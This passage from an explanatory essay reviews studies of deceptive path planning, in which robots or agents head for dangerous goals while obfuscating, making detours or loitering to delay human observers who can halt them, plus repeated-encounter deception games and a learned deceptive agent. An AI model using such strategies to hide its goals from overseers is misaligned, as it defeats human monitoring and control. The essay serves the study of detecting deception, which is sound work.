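Participants could press "Suspicious" to notify security, and after that they could press "Stop" to halt the agent. They could also press "Safe" at any time, which ended the video. In each domain, they saw five kinds of behaviour, each with a different layout. Two were direct approaches, one to a safe goal and one to a dangerous goal. The other three headed for a dangerous goal less openly:

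- *Obfuscation* kept the dangerous goal about as probable as at least one safe goal for as long as possible.
- *Deception* went halfway to the dangerous goal, made a detour to a random place and repeated this until it was close.
- *Loitering* went directly to the area around the dangerous goal and moved about at random before finishing.

The obfuscation condition is closest to *k* = 2, but it requires near-equal probabilities, which the k-count doesn't. Only one safe goal has to match the dangerous one, even in the delivery domain, which had seven possible goals.

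The detours don't quite fit Masters and colleagues' own definition of deception, which requires another candidate goal to be at least as probable as the true one, because the random places were deliberately not candidate goals. A detour might make a viewer think the robot had harmless business elsewhere, without making any candidate goal more likely.

| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Stopped | Marked safe | Steps before flag | Distance from danger at flag | Steps from flag to stop |
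|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 52.9% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 6% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Deception (detours) | 88.4% | 79.1% | 11.6% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 9.2% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |

Obfuscation prevented few alarms. People flagged it in 84.7 percent of trials, seven percentage points less often than a direct approach to danger. With about 86 trials for each behaviour, the difference is about six trials, and Masters and colleagues report no separate test of it.

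People who flagged a direct approach did so after 16.2 steps on average, compared with 23.9 for obfuscation and 30.2 for the detours. The difference between obfuscation and the detours just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

Much of this delay may reflect longer plans. Masters and colleagues also give the time from flag to stop as a share of the whole plan. Dividing the average time by the average share gives estimated plan lengths of about 21 actions for a direct approach to danger, 31 for obfuscation and 42 for the detours. On these rough figures, people raised the alarm 77 percent of the way through a direct approach, 78 percent through an obfuscated one and 72 percent through one with detours. An ambiguous robot would then have gained time by taking longer to arrive, and people would have caught it at about the same stage of its journey.

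The published statistics don't settle whether behaviour affected timing after adjusting for plan length. Masters and colleagues write that their results on timing held when they scaled the number of steps by plan length. Later, they report that the domain mattered more than the behaviour after this adjustment, and give the effect of behaviour as *F* = 7.67 with *p* = 0.687. These numbers are incompatible, because an *F* of that size in a sample like theirs would mean a p-value far below 0.001. Behaviour still affected the timing if the *F* is right, but had no detectable effect if the *p* is right.

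A robot's distance from danger when someone reacts is better evidence that obfuscation hid something, since a long plan doesn't by itself reduce that distance. When people flagged an obfuscating robot, it was 11.3 steps from the nearest dangerous goal on average, compared with 14.7 for a direct approach. In an analysis that combined obfuscation with the detours, these robots got significantly closer. But the distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.8 steps for obfuscation.

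Even a real delay wouldn't show what the observers believed. Someone who hasn't yet pressed "Suspicious" may think the robot is harmless, be unable to decide or be waiting for more evidence. Masters and colleagues invited participants to explain their choices afterwards, but did not ask them to name a goal or give probabilities as they watched. Pressing "Safe" is the closest the study has to a measure of false belief. People did so in 9.4 percent of obfuscation trials (about eight) and 6 percent of direct approaches to danger (about five). Few people therefore reached the wrong conclusion, and obfuscation made little difference to the number.

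Obfuscation also did not make people slower to go from "Suspicious" to "Stop". They took about two and a half steps, the same as for a direct approach. With loitering, they took about eight.

An observer who thinks a safe goal and a dangerous one are equally likely has good reason to raise the alarm. Suppose stopping a harmless robot does 1 unit of harm and letting a saboteur through does 10. She should then stop the robot if the chance of danger is above 1/11, which is far below an even chance. If all the remaining goals were equally likely and only one was dangerous, there would have to be more than 11 of them for the robot to get past her. The k-count doesn't capture this, because it treats safe and dangerous goals alike. A plan that left only three goals possible, all dangerous, would be 3-ambiguous, but she should still stop the robot.

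The participants were also unusually alert. Masters and colleagues told them to look for suspicious activity and warned them that some robots might have been manipulated. In the warehouse and hospital, they added that the robots knew they were being watched. Four out of five videos showed an agent heading for a dangerous goal, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have done well by flagging nearly everything. A guard who sees a thousand innocent visitors for every thief might let ambiguous approaches pass much more often.

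The results also depend on only 30 participants and on the domains they watched. In the delivery network, people raised the alarm after 17.3 steps on average, compared with 23.2 in the hospital and 27.8 in the warehouse, and they were more likely to flag a safe approach. In preliminary tests, people had often found the agents' actions hard to interpret, so confusion may have caused some of the early alarms. The warehouse robot has more difficulty maintaining ambiguity because it can push boxes but not pull them, and a single push can permanently rule out a goal. Even so, responses to obfuscation did not differ significantly between the three domains.

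### Repeated encounters

The best strategy for a single encounter may fail when the observer has seen it before. If a robot always exaggerates its movement towards the wrong one of two goals, an observer who notices this can choose the other. In their last study, Dragan and colleagues had a robot try to deceive people repeatedly, and found that exaggeration, the most effective strategy in a single encounter, was no longer effective.

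They analysed this situation as a game in which the robot either signals its real goal or lies, and the person either trusts the signal or assumes the opposite. The person gains 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. If the robot lies with probability *q*, the person scores 1 − 2*q* on average by trusting the signal and 2*q* − 1 by distrusting it. The robot can keep the person from gaining on average only by lying exactly half the time. Each movement then clearly suggests one goal, but an observer who knows the strategy learns nothing from it and is as undecided as if the robot had moved straight between the two goals.

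Ambiguous routes can also become predictable. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested such routes on a neural network first trained on honest shortest routes. The network was then exposed to a deceptive agent 400 times, on maps with five candidate destinations. Each time, it received the first 40 to 60 percent of the route and gave each destination a probability. Afterwards it received the full route and the true destination, and adjusted its predictions.

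Cao and colleagues included the ambiguity methods of Liu and colleagues and of Lewis and Miller in their experiment, which they repeated 100 times. Liu and colleagues' method worked fairly well when the network had seen only honest routes. But its routes hardly changed from one encounter to the next, so the network learned which first moves led to which destinations. By the last encounter, the network identified the true destination early in the route.

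Their own agent changes its behaviour after each encounter and tries to anticipate what the observer will learn. Its training rewards it for keeping the observer's probability for the true destination low and her probabilities for all five destinations about equal, so it combines misleading her with leaving her undecided. Throughout the 400 encounters, it kept the probability of the true destination lower than any other method did, but its routes were slightly longer. In another test, simulated pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever destination the network rated most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the network gained experience, but they caught this one least often.

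The network succeeded because an agent's route usually depended on its true goal, even when the route was meant to be ambiguous. Kulkarni and colleagues' method picks a decoy true goal at random, which is designed to remove this dependence as long as the agent keeps the same set of *k* goals. Cao and colleagues didn't test plans of this kind, which would also need an observer with a partial view.

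### Varying *k* itself

None of these studies varied *k* with human observers. Liu and colleagues came closest by comparing three destinations with five, but they changed how many goals were listed at the start, not how many a route left possible. Going from three destinations to five also lowers the odds of a correct random guess from one in three to one in five, so a longer list would lower people's accuracy even if the agent hid nothing.

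The port with three colours of crate would allow a more direct test, because reordering the same two actions changes the count from one to three. Participants could read the informants' reports, tick every goal that was still possible, give each a probability and then decide whether to stop the ship. Experimenters could test other values of *k*, without changing the list of goals or the length of the plan, by using five colours and having the informants describe the loaded crate more or less precisely, for example as "red", "red or blue", or just "a crate".

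Such a test would also show whether people's lists match the belief states the definition assumes. In the twelve-action blocks plan, an observer has to think of three explanations that fit the same signals. Someone who thought of only one would be certain of one goal, possibly the wrong one, even though the plan is 3-ambiguous.
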